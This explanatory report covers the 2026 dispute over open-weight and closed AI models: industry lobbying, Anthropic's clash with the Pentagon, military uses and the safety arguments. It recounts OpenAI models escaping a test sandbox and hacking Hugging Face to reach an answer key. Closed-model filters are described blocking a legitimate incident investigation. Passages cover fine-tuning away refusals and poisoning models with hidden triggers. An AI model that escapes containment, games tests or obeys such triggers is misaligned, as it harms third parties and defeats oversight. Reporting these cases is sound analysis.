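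The first 25 signatories included the chip maker Nvidia and the computer maker Dell, software and cloud companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Box and ServiceNow, the security company CrowdStrike, and the defence contractor Palantir. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator and non-profits including Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed. The developers among them, including Meta, the French company Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection, had all published model weights. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and Meta was still keeping Muse Spark closed, so Tom's Hardware slightly overstated the case when it said that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model.

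OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign on the first day, although Altman wrote that he was "glad to see this". By 25 July OpenAI was among 32 signatories, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google signed the same weekend. By 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

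Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted the signatories' high-minded language and looked for each one's business interest. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which sells a programming service built on other companies' models, wants those models to be cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". The administration had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market a few weeks earlier, and Forlini guessed that OpenAI feared officials would decide which models companies may offer.

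On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members included SpaceX's AI division and Thinking Machines, to argue that regulators should treat open models as defensive assets. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered late on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Whether weights are public hardly matters to that threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

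Amodei's second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei accepted that open weights may carry more risk, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, which Amodei said had never been the goal.

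Amodei instead asked the United States to stop the sale and smuggling of powerful chips to China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He also asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He thought the testing would have to include China and that limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible.

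Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to build or help defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence against it would take years. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

### The charge of regulatory capture

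Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they regulate. Critics such as Sacks argue that the closed laboratories are exaggerating a danger so that the government will remove their cheaper rivals. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) relies less on the companies' motives, arguing that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

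OpenAI and Anthropic have a real financial interest in keeping AI closed. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios pointed out that cheap open models could reduce their profits just when they needed to prove they could make money. In the invented example, the leader would gain $120 million a year from a ban. But a company can sincerely fear a danger and also profit from the remedy, so its interest is a reason to look harder at the evidence, not to dismiss it.

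Amodei's denial of wanting a ban addresses only part of the charge. Mandatory testing would apply equally to open and closed models but would be harder on developers of open ones. If a closed model fails a test on biological weapons, its developer can put a filter between the model and its users, and update the filter whenever somebody gets past it. A developer of open weights must make the model safe even after users fine-tune it to remove the safeguards. A strict test could therefore let a closed model through and stop an equally capable open one. That result is correct if the risk is as large as Amodei believes, even though Anthropic would profit from it, but if the risk is small, it is regulatory capture, whether or not anyone intended it.

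Anthropic has a more direct financial interest in its demand for action on distillation, because distillation lets other laboratories get much of the benefit of its spending on training. The letter's signatories also accepted action against unlawful copying, but the two sides disagree about how much training on other models' outputs is unlawful. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict models that developers had built independently.

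Some evidence suggests that these companies' motives are not purely commercial. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a milder version without these requirements. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would not ask for more inspection of itself, though large companies can absorb the fixed cost of tests more easily than small ones. Amodei was also among 1,324 employees of leading AI companies who asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. A slowdown would limit their own companies, but it might also preserve their lead.

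According to Business Standard, the administration told developers in early August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. The outcome so far does not look like regulatory capture by the closed laboratories, since they faced a burden that their open rivals escaped. The lawmakers who proposed a "kill switch" for AI models in July pose a greater threat to open weights, because the developer of an open model could not comply. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the lawmakers' alarm came from an attack by one of OpenAI's closed models.

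Supporters of open models can also be suspected of self-interest. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir had argued publicly that open models would help customers control costs, and both companies sell those customers the software and services around the model. Nvidia would benefit from the letter's call for public funding for computing, while Amodei's proposed limits on chip sales to China would reduce its sales.

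### Size or source of income

The Business Software Alliance, which lobbied against the encryption controls in the 1990s, took the same side on AI. Its *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), written in August by its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, asks the government not to exclude open models from federal purchases. Espinel also argues that responsibility should depend on how an organisation uses a model, not on how the developer released it. Under that liability rule, the hypothetical trailing lab would keep publishing.

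In early December, the association again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that their benefits, including lower costs, reached every industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Espinel says that software companies build with both open and closed models and want to keep that choice. She does not ask them to publish their own software, and most of them sell it closed, as they did in the 1990s.

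| Company | Main income | Its own models | The July letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Publishes weights | Signed on the first day |
| Meta | Advertising | Mixed, with Muse Spark opened in October | Signed on the first day |
| Replit | Software built on others' models | Made none | Signed on the first day |
| Google | Advertising, with cloud services | Leading models closed, smaller ones open | Signed within days |
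| OpenAI | Access to models | Leading models closed, smaller ones open | Signed within days |
| Anthropic | Access to models | Closed | Did not sign |

A company's size explains little about whether it favours closed AI. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google are all larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign for open weights alongside small companies such as Arcee AI. Most of the biggest companies have opposed restrictions on what others may publish, although Tyler expected them to be the strongest advocates of closed AI.

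A company's source of income predicts much more, especially about how it releases its own models. OpenAI and Google keep closed the models they can charge most for and give away smaller ones, while Nvidia gives models away to sell chips. Income is a weaker guide to who signed the letter, since signing a call to avoid "premature" restrictions required OpenAI and Google to give up almost nothing. It also cannot explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic refused, because both sell access to their models. The most likely reason is Amodei's beliefs about the danger.

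Size and income are also hard to separate among the leading laboratories. Only a company with billions of dollars can train a leading model, so every company that depends on selling access to one is large, and size could easily be mistaken for the reason they favour closed release. Alibaba is a cleaner comparison because it was about as large in November 2026 as in August, when it published its best model, but by November it had a model it could sell in competition with the American leaders.

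## What armies and intelligence agencies want

Tyler's forecast named the military before the large companies. An army doesn't make money from software, but it has three interests in it that can conflict. As a user, it wants software it can run on its own terms in wartime. As a builder, it usually wants to keep its best work secret. It also tries to deny useful software to adversaries, as the NSA did with encryption from the 1970s to the 1990s. Only this last aim gives it a direct reason to restrict what other people publish.

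### Open source in the Pentagon before 2026

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has long encouraged its staff to use open source software. In October 2009 its chief information officer's office issued a memorandum to clear up misunderstandings that had discouraged them. The memorandum classed nearly all open source software as commercial software, which buyers already had to consider before ordering custom-made programs. It listed advantages such as review by many outsiders, the freedom to change code quickly in response to new threats, and less dependence on one supplier. It also explained that the department could generally modify such programs for its own use without publishing the changes.

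Under a second memorandum, in January 2022, staff were to adopt existing government or open source software if they could, buy a proprietary product if nothing suitable existed, and write new code only as a last resort. The memorandum also warned that outsiders who maintain code in a critical system could slip something malicious into it, and that careless publication of the department's own code could reveal its innovations to an adversary.

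Military and intelligence agencies have also published software. In December 2000 the NSA released Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), an addition to the Linux kernel that limits what each program can access, so that an attacker who takes over one program does not control the whole machine. Linux's maintainers built it into the standard kernel in 2003, and Android phones now use it. In 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool whose existence WikiLeaks had revealed two years earlier. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, opened a public catalogue of software from its data-analysis research in 2014. In 2021 it published tools for testing machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them.

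The agencies lose little from these releases. SELinux protects the government's own computers, many of which run the same software as everyone else's, and Ghidra is just as useful to the NSA when other people have it. But the agency keeps some of the software flaws it discovers secret, because a flaw is useless for spying once the maker has fixed it.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon's dependence on a closed AI model became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.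 They barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's authorisation. Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The following January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary and chief technology officer of the department. Amodei thought Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing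 law had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a veto over lawful operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

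Michael also had a practical fear, which *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, which supplied Claude to the armed forces as part of its own software, whether the military had used the model in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael began to wonder "what if this software went down", or refused an instruction, during the next operation. At the time Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work. In the lawsuit that followed, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

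Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Any commander could reasonably worry about this. The argument is weaker against Anthropic's two limits. If the department had no interest in either use, it would have lost little by promising to avoid them, although it would have conceded that a supplier may ask for such promises.

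On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let someone sabotage military systems. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that this would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

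Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

Michael had justified the decision in a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands over the model it cannot reach the deployed copy or switch it off. The evidence also showed that the copy stays the same until somebody replaces it, and that the department tests each new version before approving it. The government dropped most of its argument, and Lin found that its case now rested on distrust of a company that had criticised the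 government in the press.

### Opposite rulings in California and Washington

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair procedure. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would. She also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". She accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

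On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers interference by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. On the majority's reading, the way a developer trains a model can make it a risk, even if the developer cannot access it after delivery.

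The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had treated what appears to be the same episode as minor, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The appeals court also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law, too, required malice.

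The courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. They disagree more sharply about motive. Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a response to a refused contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against the Department of War (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

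Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second still lets the department exclude Anthropic from its contracts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. If so, a closed supplier that attaches conditions to military use risks losing more than one contract.

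Michael has not softened his position. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These exclusions are much broader than the two Lin described.

### The suppliers that replaced Anthropic

The Pentagon concluded that it should never again depend on one AI company. In March Michael said that the leading models were proving largely interchangeable, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its secret and most highly classified networks. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promised a design that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning that the department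 can always change suppliers.

Michael told CNBC that the new suppliers included "open source, which is a new effort here at the department", along with proprietary model companies and cloud providers (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). He must have meant AI models, since the department has long used ordinary open source software. His second reason, given in the same interview, was that Chinese open models had "infiltrated a lot of different companies" and he wanted an American alternative (Jain's *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (2026)).

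| Supplier | What it mainly offered in May | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron models | Yes |
| Reflection | Models still in development | None released in May, but some by late July |
| OpenAI and Google | ChatGPT and Gemini | Smaller models only |
| SpaceX | Grok | Leading models closed |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Cloud computing | Not the reason for their selection, though Amazon published Ergo in December |

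Nvidia was thus the only one of the eight mainly offering a model that anyone could already download. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, planned to publish its models but had released none, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* suggested that Reflection might give the department private test versions before releasing its models publicly.

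Most of the work moved to closed models. On 31 August the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, which had begun with Google's Gemini. By then more than 1.7 million of its roughly three million staff had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. In September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete.

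Changing suppliers did not end suppliers' conditions. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports Michael as saying that the eight companies had agreed to "all lawful use cases". Yet OpenAI says that its contracts with the department exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Those limits seem similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI also says that companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone, which may have made its version easier to accept. How the two promises can be reconciled depends on contract language that neither side has fully published.

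### Why a downloaded model appeals to a military user

How much a supplier can interfere depends on where the model runs and who may change it. If a naval staff uses a hosted AI model to sort reports of ship movements, the developer can change the model or close the account at any time. A cut cable would also end the service, and losing it would matter more at sea than in an office.

The staff could instead run a closed model inside a government network, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. The developer then cannot switch it off or watch what the staff does. But the staff needs a contract to keep using the model, and the developer decides what the contract allows, whether to supply the next version and how to train it. If training has taught the model to refuse certain requests, the staff must ask the developer for a different one.

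With open weights, the staff keeps its copy of the model whatever the developer later decides. It can fine-tune the model on its own reports and try to train away unwanted refusals without asking anyone. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes open weights more attractive, because if training by an outside company is itself a security risk, a buyer can respond by retraining an open model but not a closed one.

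Palantir sells this arrangement to government agencies. According to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026), the product lets them deploy and control open models in their own environments. Nvidia titled its announcement *Open Models, Closed Environments*, which fairly describes what many armies seem to want.

Cyber Command, the part of the US military that conducts hacking operations, goes further. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in spring 2026 that it was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, in case its operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* quotes him as wanting "no politics" in the choice. He did not say that the command was using a Chinese model. It could not use a closed Chinese service for the same work, because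 the company running the service would see every request.

A military that downloads a model's weights still faces risks. Michael feared that a rogue developer could "poison" a model so that it failed or misled the military when it mattered. A Chinese developer could do the same, and the military would have to rely on testing to detect it. Running the model on an isolated network stops it from sending secrets to its developer, but not from giving bad advice when it encounters a trigger the developer chose. A military that runs its own model also needs its own engineers and chips.

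The evidence from 2026 suggests that the Pentagon, as a user of AI, wants control and spare suppliers. It can get them through open weights or through competing closed suppliers on permissive terms, and it has used closed suppliers more. Neither approach gives it a reason to stop other people from publishing models. As a user, it gains when more good models are available, much as the rest of the Defense Department stood to gain from commercial encryption in the 1990s.

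### Secrecy and early access

Permissive licences let a military fine-tune a copy of an open model on classified material without publishing the result. Novotny discussed how the command would teach a model to spare hospitals and schools if it trained one "to go hack an entire country". No agency would post such a model online, since the agency's targets could study it and fix the weaknesses it exploited.

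Armed forces therefore take more from open release than they contribute. They use published models and release tools such as SELinux, but keep secret the models they adapt for intelligence or attack. This supports the part of Tyler's forecast about an army's own software, although an army could keep its own models secret and still hope that everyone else publishes.

Intelligence agencies can also benefit when a company keeps a strong model closed. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and gave early access to selected organisations. Axios reported that the NSA was among the few agencies that had it, while the civilian agency responsible for protecting government networks did not. The NSA was therefore using a model from a company that the Pentagon was calling a security threat.

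Anthropic widened this access in stages. On 1 December it made Claude Mythos 5.2 available to vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through an Amazon cloud region for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in the earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed, so the number is a poor measure of how much security improved.

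Such a head start is valuable to an agency that breaks into computers because its targets have not yet found the same flaws. Releasing the weights publicly would end that advantage, so the NSA had a motive to favour closure of the kind Tyler described. But Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, and the fact that the NSA benefited is not evidence that it asked Anthropic to do so.

### Denying AI to adversaries

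The Pentagon's public demands on developers have been mild so far. In June Michael said that companies releasing models with "weaponization potential", such as the closed model Mythos, had a duty to be careful, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for checking software for weaknesses, and Michael wanted companies to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days. He said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed that this was sensible. The government could use that time to protect power grids and hospitals before attackers got similar tools. A month's delay is much less than the control the NSA once sought over cryptography research, and the administration later left open-weight models out of its voluntary tests. Its export order of June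 2026 was harsher, but in these remarks Michael did not call for a law against publishing weights.

The strongest security argument for closed release is that China's army can use open models. Most of what outsiders know about this use comes from research papers and purchasing records. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper from that June in which Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a tool called ChatBIT. They had built it by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer military questions and process intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no way to take the model back. It called the use unauthorised and dismissed the model as outdated. Days later it allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

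In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records linked to the army and the defence industry. In October Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen army tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show what officers hoped to buy, and Reuters could not establish whether all the systems had been built.

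These reports predate Kimi K3 and its successor, so they are a weak guide to what Chinese units run at the end of 2026. They suggest that the Chinese army moved from an American open model to domestic ones as soon as the domestic ones were good enough. ChatBIT shows that publishing weights can help an adversary's army. By December 2026, though, the strongest open-weight model was Chinese, so Chinese officers would have lost little from a ban on American open weights. American officers would have lost more, because they would have had to choose between closed suppliers and the Chinese models that Michael wanted to replace.

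## The safety case for keeping AI closed, and the replies

Tyler named armies and large companies in his forecast, but he was answering the first commenter in the 2012 thread, who wanted secrecy for a different reason. That commenter feared that a reckless group would copy a breakthrough. Many safety researchers and the heads of some AI companies have since made the same argument.

The safety case for keeping AI closed has four premises: capable models can do great harm, nobody can recall weights once they are published, users can remove the safeguards in those weights, and attackers gain more from capable models than defenders do. It needs all four. If a developer could recall weights, for example, it could publish a model, watch what happened and withdraw it if necessary. If defenders gained more than attackers, the permanence of a release would be an advantage.

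### Harm from capable models

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts millions of public models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The AI system then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. It ran the whole campaign autonomously, taking many thousands of separate actions.

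Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the attackers were OpenAI's models, including one it had not yet released. OpenAI had turned off their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they reached the answer key. The article cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours, when a skilled person would have needed weeks.

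The attack is good evidence that models can seriously harm computer systems. It is weaker evidence for keeping weights private, because OpenAI had not published the weights of these models. Keeping a model closed can stop strangers from misusing it, but the public still depends on the developer being careful. Uren expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of similar attacks, and that somebody would then remove their safeguards.

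An older reply is that few people who want to do harm can use advanced technology. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, observed that terrorist groups made little use of the many dangerous technologies already described in public sources. They thought that people who join such groups can rarely turn published research into working systems, but admitted that nobody could measure how much protection this gives. This protection is weaker if a model can do the engineering itself, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

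### Releases that nobody can undo

Hardly anyone disputes that an open release is permanent. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. People disagree about how much the permanence matters.

One answer is to compare each release with what people can already get. Moonshot AI applied this test to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The company did not want to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of the best existing models, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot AI's own hacking test, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a competing open model, scored 85.7%. A hacker who already had DeepSeek's model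 would therefore have gained little from K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot AI also pointed out that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is weaker, because a closed developer can refuse a request or close an account, so two equally capable models may not be equally risky. Judging open models this way would also let them become as dangerous as closed ones, as long as they arrived a few months later. The delay still has some value if defenders use it to fix their systems.

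Another answer is that restrictions push people towards models that nobody monitors. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, users will turn to informal channels and foreign providers. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is evidence that people evade office rules, but it is little help in judging whether a would-be attacker could still obtain a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to publish.

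Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more persuasive about how closure harms poorer countries. Most countries lack the chips to train an advanced model. The United States and China have 49 of the world's cloud regions with AI chips, and all other countries together have 52. A government that cannot download a model must send its data to a foreign company or do without one.

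Gomes accepts that openness helps these countries but also lets people remove safeguards, and proposes putting controls in the hardware. Chips could produce a record proving what they had run, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could check it. The proposal would leave open weights in circulation but depends on replacing older chips and on cooperation between rival governments.

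### Safeguards that users can remove

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can do this to open-weight models quickly and easily. Gomes reports that the AI Security Institute similarly found existing protections against tampering insufficient in 2025.

Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. In 2024 Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of an open Llama model and, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, a closed OpenAI model. This shows that closed weights alone are not enough. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training examples, reject the job, test the result or end the service. The publisher of open weights can do none of these things, so the problem is much easier to fix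 in a closed model.

Some open models have few effective safeguards to remove. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested it. The Decoder reported that K3 was far behind leading American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. At that point, K3's limited skill restricted it more than its safeguards did.

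The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness. The White House had accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about hacking. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's safeguards also limited what a competitor's open model could do.

### Leaving the skill out of the model

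Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals, but teaching a model a skill it never learned takes more work. A developer can therefore try to keep dangerous skills out during training. Moonshot AI did this with K3.1 Pro and measured the effect by comparing two versions of the model.

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

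The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the binary and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing while the program's usual protections were on. It had three attempts at each task. The released version scored 81%, the unrestricted one 90.5% and K3 33.3%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot AI wanted to keep because customers pay for it. Removing more hacking ability would probably have made the model worse at programming. Removing knowledge of dangerous biology may reduce a developer's sales less, since few customers use a coding assistant to study viruses.

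### Attackers and defenders

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. The company first asked closed models to read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

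The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. Running the model there also meant that the stolen credentials in the log were not sent outside the company. Fortune (2026) noted that the choice of model received more attention than the attack.

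Uren uses the case to argue against a ban on foreign open models. Hugging Face was more careful, although its business depends on open models. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they could run themselves.

The case shows that strict safeguards can hurt the people they should protect. A closed developer could reduce the problem by vetting security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2. But vetting does not help a company that never applied, and even a vetted company has to send its secrets to someone else. An attacker, though, can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. The case also concerns an investigation, so it is weaker evidence on whether open models help defenders prevent attacks.

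Moonshot AI argues that open models help prevent attacks by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security check. This is plausible because a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every user. But attackers can still exploit the flaw if they find it first or if users are slow to install the repair.

Biology gives defenders much less time than software does, as Amodei argued in his July statement for Anthropic. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid vaccines. An open model that helps both sides equally could still be a disaster if attackers need weeks and defenders need years. The premise that attackers gain more is much stronger for biology than for software, and evidence from Hugging Face cannot settle whether it holds for viruses.

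### Copying an open project

Supporters of open development also worry about who will control powerful AI. In a LessWrong discussion in 2010, a commenter argued, much as Tyler did two years later, that open-source software would spread power more evenly and make it less likely that a corrupt organisation would run the most advanced machine intelligence. The commenter's evidence was that the worst abuses in the software industry seemed to come from companies with closed programs. If the leaders of an open project behave badly, others can copy it and run an ethical version, as the founders of LibreOffice had just done.

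A critic replied that this had cause and effect backwards, and that open-source projects treat users better because organisations that would abuse people do not publish their code. The critic added that a copy can give people good software of their own but does not stop somebody else from running a harmful system, so a more ethical version of a dangerous AI would not save humanity from the original.

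The first commenter held that the ability to leave does discipline a project's owners, whatever sort of organisation publishes the code. The commenter also thought that good software was a defence, since people who have it can anticipate attacks and prepare for them. People would be much worse off facing a harmful system that ran secret code on someone else's server if they had nothing comparable of their own. The commenter believed secrecy could not keep machine intelligence from bad actors, and so advised limiting the damage they could do.

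The critic was right that people can copy only published projects. But the commenter's point about defence does not depend on the harmful system being open, and the Hugging Face case supports it. Nobody outside OpenAI could copy the models that attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could investigate them with a different model. However, it had days to do so, and the critic was worried about an AI powerful enough to leave no second chance.

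Snarles, a LessWrong user, made a related argument in *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*. The post defines a singleton as a single power that rules most of humanity. Snarles thought one was less likely to arise if many groups developed AGI at about the same pace and shared their discoveries. Snarles also wanted researchers to share advances in cryptography, because a power that could secretly read everyone's messages would have a great military advantage.

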